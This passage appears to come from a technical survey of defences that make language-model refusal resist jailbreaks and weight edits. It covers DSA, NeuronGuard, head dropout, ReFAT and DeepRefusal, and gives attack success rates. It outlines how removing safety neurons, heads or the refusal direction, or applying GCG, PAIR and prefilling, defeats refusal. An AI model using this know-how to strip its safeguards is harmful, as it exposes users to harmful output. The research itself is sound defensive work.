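| someone removes two of the neurons | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| someone removes sixteen of the neurons | – | −0.2 |
| a prompt cuts every neuron's contribution by 80% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| a prompt adds 4.0 in favour of compliance elsewhere | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Spreading the margin across neurons helps greatly when some of them are removed. It makes no difference in the last two rows, because a prompt doesn't remove neurons and can affect all twenty at once. If they all respond to the same signal from an earlier layer, a prompt that suppresses this signal deactivates them all. Redundancy protects against prompts only to the extent that an attack leaves some of the neurons unaffected.

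Random dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, can encourage such spreading. If each neuron drops out with probability $p$ and the survivors are scaled up by $1/(1-p)$, the average margin stays the same, but its variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2,$$

where $c_j$ is neuron $j$'s contribution. The sum of squares is 8.0 for the two neurons and 0.8 for the twenty. At $p = 0.15$, the margin's standard deviation is therefore 1.19 in one case and 0.38 in the other. Both of the two neurons drop out together 2.25% of the time, and the model then complies. With twenty, at least sixteen would have to drop out at once. Training penalises these failures, so it favours the spread-out arrangement.

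### Distributed Safety Alignment

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, combine dropout with a targeted mask. Their method, Distributed Safety Alignment (DSA), works on feed-forward neurons:

1. Score each neuron by how much switching it off would raise the loss on a refusal. For activation $a$ and refusal loss $L$, the score is the average of $\max(0, -a\,\partial L/\partial a)$ over harmful requests and token positions.
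2. Switch off the 8,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 1.5% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and keep them off throughout training.
3. At each training step, also switch off a random 15% of the other neurons.
4. Train the feed-forward weights on refusals and on ordinary answers, then switch all the neurons back on.

Unlike Wei and colleagues' score, this one keeps only neurons that support refusal. The training objective is

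$$\min_{\theta_{\text{ff}}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals to harmful requests and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ the loss on good answers to harmless ones. The model computes both with the neurons switched off, so it also has to stay useful without them.

For the main test, Xie, Shi and colleagues removed about 3,700 neurons from each trained model, selecting them separately for each model, and then gave it 313 harmful requests. The comparison methods were ordinary safety training and SafeNeuron, which freezes the safety neurons during training so that training has to build refusal into other neurons. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer after the removal.

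| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 78.3 | 58.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.3 | 81.5 | 17.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 19.8 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 87.2 | 40.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 |

They then repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-7B, each time finding and removing the neurons that had become most important. The rate rose from 2.9% to 12.1% after the second round and 12.5% after the third, by which point the model had lost 10,191 neurons. In a separate test, the original model reached a preset level of refusal loss after losing 183 neurons, and the DSA version after losing 8,004. Refusal in the trained model doesn't depend on a few neurons.

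It is less clear that the mask and dropout are responsible. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, Xie, Shi and colleagues compared DSA with plain fine-tuning and with versions that used only the mask or only dropout. After the main removal attack, the three alternatives gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers, compared with 9 for DSA and 279 for the original model. Plain fine-tuning therefore achieved at least 89% of the reduction without disabling anything.

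DSA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on ARC from 59.2% to 62.6% and on GSM8K from 73.6% to 80.7%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%. Abilities also held up after the first round of removal, so the low attack success rate isn't a sign of a broken model, though Xie, Shi and colleagues don't give ability figures for the later rounds. These results depend on how many neurons are masked. With 1,000 masked, the model answered only 32.5% of harmless requests. Of the five mask sizes the researchers tried, only 8,000 neurons raised accuracy on ARC, while the others lowered it by three to four points. They chose 8,000 using some of the same attacks as the evaluation, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

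### NeuronGuard

DSA chooses its masked neurons once. *NeuronGuard*, by Gao, Quan and colleagues, updates the choice as the model changes. It is designed for developers who are fine-tuning a model for some other task, such as classifying film reviews, and want to make it safer at the same time. Training repeats these steps:

1. Every 200 steps, fit a linear classifier in each layer that separates 750 harmful prompts from 750 harmless ones by their activations. Select the 5% of neurons with the largest weights towards "harmful".
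2. Run the model on harmful prompts twice, once normally and once with the selected neurons set to zero.
3. Compute a safety loss from both runs and a task loss from the developer's own data.
4. If the two losses call for conflicting changes to the weights, remove the conflicting part from one of them, chosen at random. Then update the weights.

The safety loss has three terms:

$$L_{\text{safe}} = L_{\text{ref}} + L_{\text{ref}}^{\text{abl}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{abl}} \,\|\, p\big).$$

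The first two terms are losses on a fixed refusal, one for the normal run and one for the run with neurons switched off. The third penalises differences between the word probabilities in the two runs. When other neurons take over refusal, the next classifier should find them, and training then suppresses those too.

Gao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. The table shows their ablation on the Llama model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The prompt attacks are PAIR, TAP, GCG, AutoDAN and Puzzler, which conveys the request through indirect clues. All figures are percentages.

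| Version | Attack success, neuron removal | Attack success, five prompt attacks (average) | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89 | 25 | 93 |
| Refusal training only | 71 | 9 | 92 |
| Without the third term | 78 | 11 | 89 |
| Without step 4's correction | 80 | 12 | 59 |
| Full method | 4 | 1 | 92 |

Suppressing neurons isn't enough to make the model resilient. Without the third term, the model withstood neuron removal slightly less well than after refusal training alone. Updating the selection of neurons also matters. When Gao and colleagues used SafeNeuron's fixed selection instead, neuron removal succeeded 29% of the time. When they updated the selection every 800 steps instead of every 200, it succeeded 26% of the time.

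In another test, an attacker who knew about the defence ran five rounds, fitting new classifiers and removing more neurons in each. The attack's success rate was 9%, compared with 83% on the undefended model. Selecting neurons with a small neural network instead of a linear classifier gave a success rate of 5%.

The effect on ability depends on the task. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 65% to 62% in Llama and from 65% to 58% in Qwen. These figures are weak evidence about over-refusal, which could be a problem because the safety loss uses only harmful prompts. The harmless prompts are used only to fit the classifiers.

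Gao and colleagues also offer a formal guarantee for NeuronGuard, but it doesn't describe the model a developer would release, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. The guarantee assumes that an attacker can exploit each of $s$ safety neurons with probability $\alpha$, and that suppression makes a share $\rho$ of them unavailable. The chance of exploiting at least one then falls from $1-(1-\alpha)^s$ to $1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$. But all the neurons are switched on again in the released model. The formula also counts an attack as successful if it exploits just one neuron, which implies that spreading refusal over more neurons would make the model easier to attack. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of success is 64% for 20 neurons and 87% for 40.

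### Dropping attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, apply the same idea to attention heads. They score each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction $r$,

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $O_h$ is the head's output at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-2-7B, the same few heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request normally but answered it in detail after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads.

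Jailbreak prompts lowered the combined score of Llama-2's eight highest-scoring heads. Different attacks affected different heads, and one attack reduced the score of a head in layer 12 to nearly zero while raising the score of another in layer 16. Redundancy could help against jailbreak prompts only if their effects are uneven in this way. But the comparison covers only the top eight heads, so it doesn't show whether the attacks also weakened the rest. The score also uses an absolute value, so it stays the same when a head reverses from +0.5 to −0.5.

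Their training method, attention-head dropout, switches off each head with probability 0.5 on harmful requests and doubles the output of the remaining heads. It switches off none on harmless requests. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -0.2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}^{\text{drop}}(y \mid x)\big] - 0.8\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The model itself generates the answers $y$ before training, in response to 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. After training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.2 points in the four models they trained, and over-refusal on a hard subset of OR-Bench changed by less than 2.5 points.

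A flatter curve doesn't always mean that the model still refuses, though. After losing 200 heads, the original Qwen-7B answered 46% of harmful requests by saying that it didn't understand them, which a harmfulness judge counts as safe.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

Refusal can be spread over many neurons and still depend on a single direction. Suppose the twenty neurons in the example all write along the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the residual stream then cancels their whole contribution of 4.0 at once. The DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B seems to have this weakness. With the refusal direction removed, it gave harmful answers to 289 of 313 requests, only 10 fewer than the original model. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, DSA reduced the number from 133 to 17.

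Two methods therefore disable the direction during training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) base their method on the observation that four types of jailbreak all shift a model's internal states away from the refusal direction. When they reset the component along this direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This doesn't prove that the attacks worked by lowering that component, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

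Their method, ReFAT, recomputes the refusal direction in every layer after every four training steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Let $H$ be the model's internal states and $R$ the refusal components at all layers. With probability $p$, training removes $R$ while the model learns to refuse a harmful request:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {}&-p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H-R)] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)] \\ &- \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)].\end{aligned}$$

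This takes much less computation than latent adversarial training, which has to search for each disturbance. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible disturbance, because directions from late layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random ones. Random directions are a weak comparison, since they seldom come close to the worst case.

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed, computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. At layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, it changes the state to

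$$h' = h - Q_\ell\, M_{\ell,t}\,(h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r,$$

where $Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Each state therefore loses its refusal component a quarter of the time. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to return to a refusal.

When the refusal direction was removed after training, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 10.4% of the time with ReFAT and 50.8% with refusal training on the same data. They succeeded 0.2% of the time with DeepRefusal and 77.7% with training on the same data that didn't remove the direction. On Llama-2-7B, removing the original model's direction no longer worked at all on the DeepRefusal model, but removing a direction computed from the trained model worked 36.9% of the time, so refusal had partly moved to a new direction instead of spreading over many.

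The two teams disagree about updating the direction. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues tried it, the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, and direction removal still succeeded 75.8% of the time. ReFAT updates its directions frequently and resists removal much better, so the outcome probably depends on details of the procedure.

Both methods mostly preserve performance on standard tests. ReFAT lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 65.9 to 65.2 and its MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 6.98. DeepRefusal had a larger effect on open-ended conversation, lowering the MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, though refusal training alone lowered it to 6.27. DeepRefusal's over-refusal rate rose with the removal probability, from 20.0% at 0 to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

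### Attackers with the weights and attackers with only a prompt

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove neurons, heads or directions. They can also fine-tune the model, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues explicitly leave out of their study. Resistance to removal may not help against fine-tuning. In Wei and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning undid refusal even with most of the critical weights frozen. Resistance to one kind of removal also doesn't guarantee resistance to another, as DSA's results on Qwen2.5-7B show.

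Someone who uses a model through a chat service can only write prompts. All the methods except DSA have results for text jailbreaks. Xie, Shi and colleagues tested DSA on plain text requests and on harmful requests written inside images. For the image requests, DSA cut harmful answers from 158 to 0 out of 313 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but ordinary safety training did the same. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DSA cut them from 267 to 1, while ordinary safety training left 265.

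Attacks succeeded much less often after training with attention-head dropout. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of one version of AutoDAN fell from 100% to 1.3%, and that of a variant of GCG fell from 74% to zero. Qwen2-7B remained more vulnerable, with rates of 21% and 8%. The main results don't include a model trained on the same answers without dropout, so they don't show how much the dropout contributed. Huang and colleagues also don't say in the main text whether they generated new attacks against the trained models.

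NeuronGuard, ReFAT and DeepRefusal do have such a control. In NeuronGuard's ablation, refusal training alone accounts for about two thirds of the reduction under prompt attacks, but only a fifth under neuron removal. The next table gives attack success rates in per cent for the two methods that remove the refusal direction.

| Method and model | Attack | Original | Same data, no removal | With removal |
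|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Llama-3-8B | GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| ReFAT, Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| ReFAT, Mistral-7B | GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| ReFAT, Mistral-7B | PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B | GCG | 24.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B | CodeAttack | 87.1 | 46.7 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal, Mistral-7B | GCG | 82.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepRefusal, Mistral-7B | CodeAttack | 86.5 | 92.5 | 73.5 |

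Disabling the refusal direction during training helps against prompts in every row, so the benefit doesn't come only from extra examples of refusal. DeepRefusal's benefit also depends on the examples that begin with a harmful answer. Without them, GCG succeeded 50% of the time on Llama-3-8B, so disabling the direction alone protected the model no better than training on those examples alone.

CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B after DeepRefusal. Yu and colleagues found that the GCG prompts that defeated ReFAT often made the model answer in another language or in very colloquial English, whereas they had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions. On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal kept attack success rates below 1% for translated requests in five languages, but those requests had no optimised suffixes.

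A model trained to refuse with its main components switched off may resist prompts better simply because its margin is larger when they are switched back on, not because refusal is spread over more components. In the earlier example, suppose training makes other neurons add another 4.0, so that the model keeps a margin of 3.0 without its original two. With all of them active, the margin is 7.0, and a prompt that adds 4.0 in favour of compliance no longer succeeds. Two new neurons adding 2.0 each would protect the model from this prompt as well as twenty adding 0.2 each. A larger margin would also explain why over-refusal grew as DeepRefusal removed the direction more often.

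Latent adversarial training is another reason to doubt that spreading is necessary. It made Llama-3-8B more resistant to prompt attacks, but Abbas and colleagues found that it concentrated refusal in Llama-2-7B. They compared the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts and split the differences into independent directions. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance, a larger share than in the ordinary chat model. To separate the effect of spreading from that of the refusal margin, researchers could compare models that refuse plain requests by the same margin but spread it over different numbers of components.

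## Do the definitions pick out the same components?

A toy model with three parts shows how far the definitions can diverge. Let the refusal margin at the first word of the answer be

$$m = A + B + C - 3,$$

so that the model refuses when $m$ is positive. On a plain harmful request the parts contribute 4, 1 and 1, and the margin is 3. Under a jailbreak they contribute 1.5, 1 and −1, and the margin is −1.5. Suppose also that an equal disturbance to each part in turn costs 2 points of margin at A, 4 at B and 1 at C.

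| Part | Plain request | Jailbreak | Plain margin without the part | Plain margin with the part disturbed | Jailbreak margin with the part's plain value restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Only A is critical, because the model still refuses plain requests without B or C. C contributes least under the jailbreak and changes sign, like the reversal neurons that Zhang and colleagues found with NeuroBreak. B is faint because it always pushes weakly towards refusal. It is also the most sensitive part, and disturbing it does more harm than removing it. This can happen in a real model if a garbled output disrupts later layers.

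LED's toxic score is based on the running total, so it would not distinguish between A, B and C. If the −3 comes first and A, B and C are consecutive layers, the total under the jailbreak favours compliance after each of them. Resilience, when defined as spread-out refusal, is a property of the whole model. A model with contributions of 2, 2 and 2 could lose any one part and still refuse.

The success of a repair depends on which component is strengthened. Doubling C lowers the jailbreak margin from −1.5 to −2.5, while tripling A raises it to 1.5. But if a different attack reduces A to zero, the margin stays at −3 no matter how much A is scaled.

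The last column of the table corresponds to activation patching. Restoring A or C brings the refusal back, so the attack worked partly through each of them. Restoring B has no effect because the attack didn't change it, yet tripling B would raise the margin to 0.5. A component can therefore be a good place for a repair even if it played no role in the failure.

Real components also affect one another. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that removing some early features (patterns in the model's internal state) can activate later, previously inactive features that support refusal. Suppose the toy model has a fourth part that adds 2 only when A is missing. The margin without A is then 1, so A no longer counts as critical, although it still contributes more than any other part.

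### Early, middle or late layers

Studies of real models disagree about which layers decide whether a model refuses. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey with its own experiments, places them early, using nearly the same block-removal test that LED used to identify its early layers. In Llama-2-7B, layer 2 was in a block whose removal undid refusal for about 76% of harmful requests, while layers after 13 were in such a block for almost none. Zhao, Li and Sun had all worked on LED, so this isn't independent confirmation.

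Their comparison across levels of analysis is more informative. They switched off neurons that help a classifier tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Separately, they shifted the model's states towards those of harmless prompts by half the states' length. The table shows the attack success rate (%) on plain harmful requests after each change. The rate was zero before either change.

| Layers changed | Neurons switched off | States shifted |
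|---|---|---|
| all | 46.8 | 92.8 |
| 2–8 | 10.8 | 66.8 |
| 12–18 | 8.0 | 58.4 |
| 22–28 | 0.4 | 54.8 |

Removing blocks points to the early layers, switching off neurons points about equally to the early and middle layers, and shifting states works almost anywhere. A shift this large can probably override a refusal wherever it is applied, so its success is weak evidence of where the model produces the refusal. The results for the three groups of neurons add up to 19.2%, less than half of the 46.8% for all layers. The gap may exist because the groups leave out a third of the layers, but neurons in one group may also compensate for those switched off in another.

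Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, favour the middle layers. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted how many harmful requests it then refused. They tested one pair of models based on Qwen and one based on Llama. In the Qwen pair, the model refused 61 of 100 harmful requests after they copied all the feed-forward weights, and 8 after they copied all the attention weights instead.

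They ran six searches, one for each pair on each of three benchmarks, copying feed-forward weights four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six, but this overstates their lead. Five blocks tied in one search and no block produced any refusals in another, so a secondary count of other safe answers decided both. On the 100 requests, copying only layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, and copying only layers 20 to 23 produced 11.

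The same experiment shows a limit of the toy model. On 30 AdvBench requests, copying layer 8 alone produced 6 refusals and copying layer 9 alone produced 5, but copying both produced only 2. That result would be very unlikely if each layer made a fixed contribution and the contributions added up.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, place the decisive layers late. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differed in a few words. While a model read the harmful prompt, they replaced its states at one layer with those from the harmless twin. The layer's score is

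$$\mathrm{IE} = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{twin}} \rVert - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{twin}} \rVert,$$

where each $P$ gives the probabilities for the next word and the star marks the run with replaced states. Across six small models, the scores were near zero in the middle layers, positive in late layers and negative in the last one.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the procedure. Replacing every state at a layer would make all later layers compute exactly what they do for the harmless twin, so every layer would get the highest possible score. Either only some of the states must have been replaced, or the two prompts' tokens did not line up. The prompts also contained no jailbreaks. In a chat model that refuses the harmful prompts, a high score marks a layer that carries the difference between refusing and answering. This is closer to the definition of a critical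 component than to an explanation of why attacks succeed.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement is only about what to call the layers. Zhao and colleagues describe layers 2 to 12 as early-to-middle, and that range includes layers 8 to 11, which Zong and colleagues call mid-network. Zhou and colleagues saw refusal words fade in "middle" layers 16 to 24, which overlap with the late group in the table above.

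The kind of intervention explains more. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied models that attach a speech input to a text model, and measured a refusal margin much like the toy model's. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin on harmful requests was 6.85. Removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts lowered it by 7.10 at layer 16 and 9.19 at layer 17, but by only 0.10 at layer 8, even though the two kinds of prompt were almost perfectly separable there too. Part of the effect came from how the harmless prompts were phrased. With more natural ones, the drop at layer 16 was 1.79, still far more than the 0.03 at layer 8.

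These results are compatible with LED's finding that early layers matter for refusal. Deleting an early layer removes all its processing, including whatever helps the model understand the request. If only one direction is removed at layer 8, the twenty layers after it can write that direction again. A layer can therefore be essential to refusal even if erasing the refusal signal there has almost no effect.

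*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also found that separating harmful from harmless prompts well did not guarantee control of refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the prompts separated best around layers 6 to 10, but the direction at layer 7 failed a test that required it to switch refusal both off and on. *HARC* suggests that this happens because the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are most alike around layer 12 and diverge most in layers 20 to 28, so the best layer for detecting harm need not be the best one for controlling refusal.

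The choice of token positions also affects which components a study finds. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the smallest changes to internal states that explain why a particular jailbreak works. In early layers these changes were mostly at the tokens of the request itself, and in middle layers they shifted towards the tokens that follow it. A study that records only the last token of the prompt will therefore tend to miss what early layers do.

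Even a single model may have more than one set of decisive layers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) distinguished refusals on safety grounds from more self-referential deflections in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the direction behind the safety refusals had an effect from layer 20 onwards, while the direction behind the deflections mattered from layer 9.

### Small samples and the activation boundary defence

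In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues attribute part of the dispute to small samples. They repeated an analysis from *JailbreakLens* that had used 100 prompts of each type and pointed to the early layers. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's states, a straight line separated harmful prompts from benign ones, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. When they used 5,000 harmful and benign prompts, a straight line could no longer separate the two, and about half of the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts.

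Sample size can't fully explain why the claims conflict. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in a 4,096-entry state, and adding prompts changes which two dimensions the plot shows. The claims also rest on different measurements, such as the position of states in one study and decoded words in another, and larger samples wouldn't remove that difference.

Gao and colleagues analyzed 32,507 prompts, including 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attacks, but tested only one model, Vicuna-7B. They found that the model's internal states for jailbreaks fall outside the region occupied by harmful prompts as early as the low layers, and that the shift is largest in the low and middle layers. They call the edge of this region the safety boundary. To estimate its distance from the states of harmful prompts, they moved those states in random directions and recorded the distance at which refusals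 fell fastest.

That distance grew with depth, which they take as further evidence that the low and middle layers are the most vulnerable. But states usually also get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them, so a shift of fixed length disturbs a late layer less. Gu and colleagues scaled their noise to the state and found that the most fragile layers of three chat models were layers 9, 14 and 17.

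The activation boundary defence (ABD) pulls states back inside the boundary while the model runs, without changing any weights. In a few layers, it replaces selected entries $x$ of the state with

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (x - \mu)\big) + \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's mean activation on 400 harmful requests. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an entry 0.2 above the mean hardly moves, while one 4 above the mean ends up 1.93 above it. Small deviations stay intact only if $\alpha\beta$ is about 1. At the values where Gao and colleagues began their search, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the function halves them.

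An automated search chose the layers and settings by maximising

$$0.8 \times \text{defence success} + 0.2 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{layers used}}{\text{all layers}}\right)$$

on requests with a shared GCG suffix. It selected layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. Gao and colleagues see this as confirmation that low and middle layers matter most, but the search started with layers 2 and 12 switched on. In Llama-2-7B it ended where it began. Starting the search from late layers would be a fairer test.

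On Vicuna-7B, ABD cut GCG's success rate from 94.7% to 1.8% and PAIR's from 71.8% to 8.5%, but AutoDAN's only from 97.5% to 79.2%. The average over six attacks fell from 55.8% to 15.7%. That is a defence rate of about 84%, well below the average of over 98% that the abstract reports. These success rates are approximate because the judge checked only for stock refusal phrases. Ratings of the model's answers to ordinary prompts did not fall.

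### The same method on different prompts

Even one method can select different components when the prompts change. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of several published methods on ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of components selected every time, divided by the number selected at least once. For the safety neurons used in SN-Tune, the overlap was between 0.48 and 0.62 in four models. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after they excluded neurons that also matter for ordinary prompts. They could not reproduce a method that selects whole layers.

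Li and colleagues conclude that these methods don't find a stable safety region. But overlap across ten sets can be low even when the sets share most of their neurons. If each set selects 100 neurons, of which 90 are common to all ten sets and 10 are unique to that set, the overlap is 90/190, or 0.47. An overlap of 0.16 could still mean that about 66 of each set's 100 neurons are common to all ten. The selections are less stable than a permanent edit would ideally require, but far from random. The study compares each method only with itself, so it doesn't show whether critical neurons are also the sensitive or reversing ones.

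### Weakness by position in the answer

Most of these measurements concern the end of the prompt or the first word of the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) locates the weakness in later positions of the answer instead of in particular components. Safety training changes the first few words most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the chat and base models' word probabilities falls from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the answer, so it skips the positions that training changed most.

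In the toy model, A, B and C might contribute 4, 1 and 1 at the first word but only 1, 0.5 and 0.5 at the twentieth. The margin at the twentieth word would then be −1, and no test at the first word would detect this. Lowering the first-word margin also doesn't always produce harmful answers. Foo and Lee lowered it by similar amounts in several models, which turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5's. DeSTA2.5 started with a higher margin, which may be part of the reason.

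Bach and colleagues argue that models learn less at later positions because the training signal weakens along the answer. A simpler possible explanation is that refusals leave little to learn at those positions, because even a base model can predict much of the rest once an answer begins with "I cannot".

They look for undertrained positions by counting base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. The count is a doubtful measure of incomplete training, because if training had changed nothing at a position, the two models would agree there and the count would be zero. In their data, the count is higher at the start of harmful answers (about 45) than later on (about 35). Most of the counted tokens are punctuation and formatting.

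The repair built on this measure works better than the measure itself would suggest. It penalises the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful answers and trains the model to imitate a teacher whose raw scores exaggerate the difference between the chat and base models:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{chat}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}.$$

The prefilling success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, with little change in general ability. On Llama-2-7B, it fell from 23.0% to 0.5%. An earlier method, which trains models to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, reached 0.8% on the same model without counting base-favoured tokens. The exaggerated teacher might explain much of the gain, and training with the teacher alone would show how much.

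### Rival definitions and different questions

Several of the definitions can't contradict one another because they measure different properties of the same model. Removing components shows which ones the model depends on to refuse plain requests, and adding noise shows where that refusal is easiest to disrupt. In the toy model, removal picks out A and noise picks out B, and both results are correct. Concentration describes how the work of refusing is spread across the whole model. Position in the answer matters for all of these definitions, since any component can be critical, faint or sensitive at one word and not at another.

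A component can't be both faint and reversed under the same attack, because its contribution is either positive or negative. But it can be faint under a role-play template and reversed under a rewritten request, so each label describes a component under a particular attack.

Zhao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also disagree about what goes wrong in late layers. In their account of LED, Zhao and colleagues say that jailbreaks mainly interfere with the later layers. Gao and colleagues say that the jailbreak has already moved the state out of the harmful region in the low layers, and the later layers may be responding normally to what they receive. Both accounts try to explain why jailbreak prompts succeed, so at most one can be right about a particular attack on a particular model. Activation patching with a refused version of the same request would help to decide between them.

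To measure how much the definitions overlap in practice, researchers could use one model and one set of requests, each in plain and jailbroken form. They would score every neuron by the effect of removing it, the effect of disturbing it, and its signed contribution under each attack, then compare the rankings. If the neurons that SN-Tune trains turned out to be the ones whose contributions change sign under PAIR, for example, that would be a strong reason to retrain them rather than amplify them.

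## What it takes to show that a repair generalises

Researchers build each repair on particular material, such as plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts or random noise. A repair generalises if it also works against attacks outside that material. Papers use the word for tests of very different difficulty. From the least demanding to the most, they are:

1. New prompts from attack types that went into the repair. Passing shows that the model hasn't merely memorised its training prompts.
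2. Attack types that did not go into the repair. Passing shows that the protection doesn't depend on one template or one style of suffix.
3. Attacks regenerated against the repaired model, with the same algorithm as before. Passing shows that the repair does more than disrupt prompts that fitted the old weights.
4. Adaptive attacks, in which someone who knows how the repair works designs the attack around it.

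Researchers can run any of these tests in other languages and on other models, and a repair that does well on a hard test in English can still fail in Bengali.

Regenerating attacks after a repair matters because an optimiser often stops once its attack succeeds. Suppose an algorithm alters each prompt until the model's refusal margin falls to −0.2. A repair that adds 0.5 to the margin makes the model refuse all of these prompts, so the attack success rate drops from 100% to zero. But if the algorithm runs again on the repaired model, it has to lower the margin by only another 0.5. Testing the repair on the old prompts doesn't show whether the algorithm can do that.

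### Where each repair stands

The table lists the most demanding prompt-based test for each of the main repairs. Studies don't always state whether they ran an attack afresh on the repaired model, so some tests may have been more demanding than the table shows.

| Repair | Built on | Most demanding test with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LAPT | plain requests, with noise inside the model | plain requests |
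| Liu and colleagues' refinement of sensitive layers | plain requests, with shifted weights | plain requests |
| DSA | plain requests, with neurons switched off | plain requests, some inside images |
| Layer skipping | jailbreaks from one collection | new prompts, same attack types |
| NeuroBreak | five attack types | new prompts, same attack types |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | harmful answers that the model wrote itself | unseen attack types |
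| LED | plain requests, plus jailbreaks to choose target layers | unseen attack types, in part |
| SN-Tune, SafeTuning, NeST, Steer2Edit | plain requests | unseen attack types |
| ABD | requests with one shared GCG suffix | unseen attack types |
| Latent adversarial training, ReFAT, DeepRefusal, attention-head dropout | plain requests, with changes inside the model | unseen attack types |
| NeuronGuard | plain requests, with neurons switched off | unseen attack types |
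| DELMAN, EVA | harmful words from plain requests | regenerated attacks |
| Circuit-guided scaling | pairs of plain prompts | regenerated attacks |

The tests of NeuronGuard also included an attacker who knew the defence, but that attacker removed neurons and wrote no new prompts. DeepRefusal was tested on translated requests, and training safety neurons on multilingual refusals helped in a language outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested NeuroBreak only in English.

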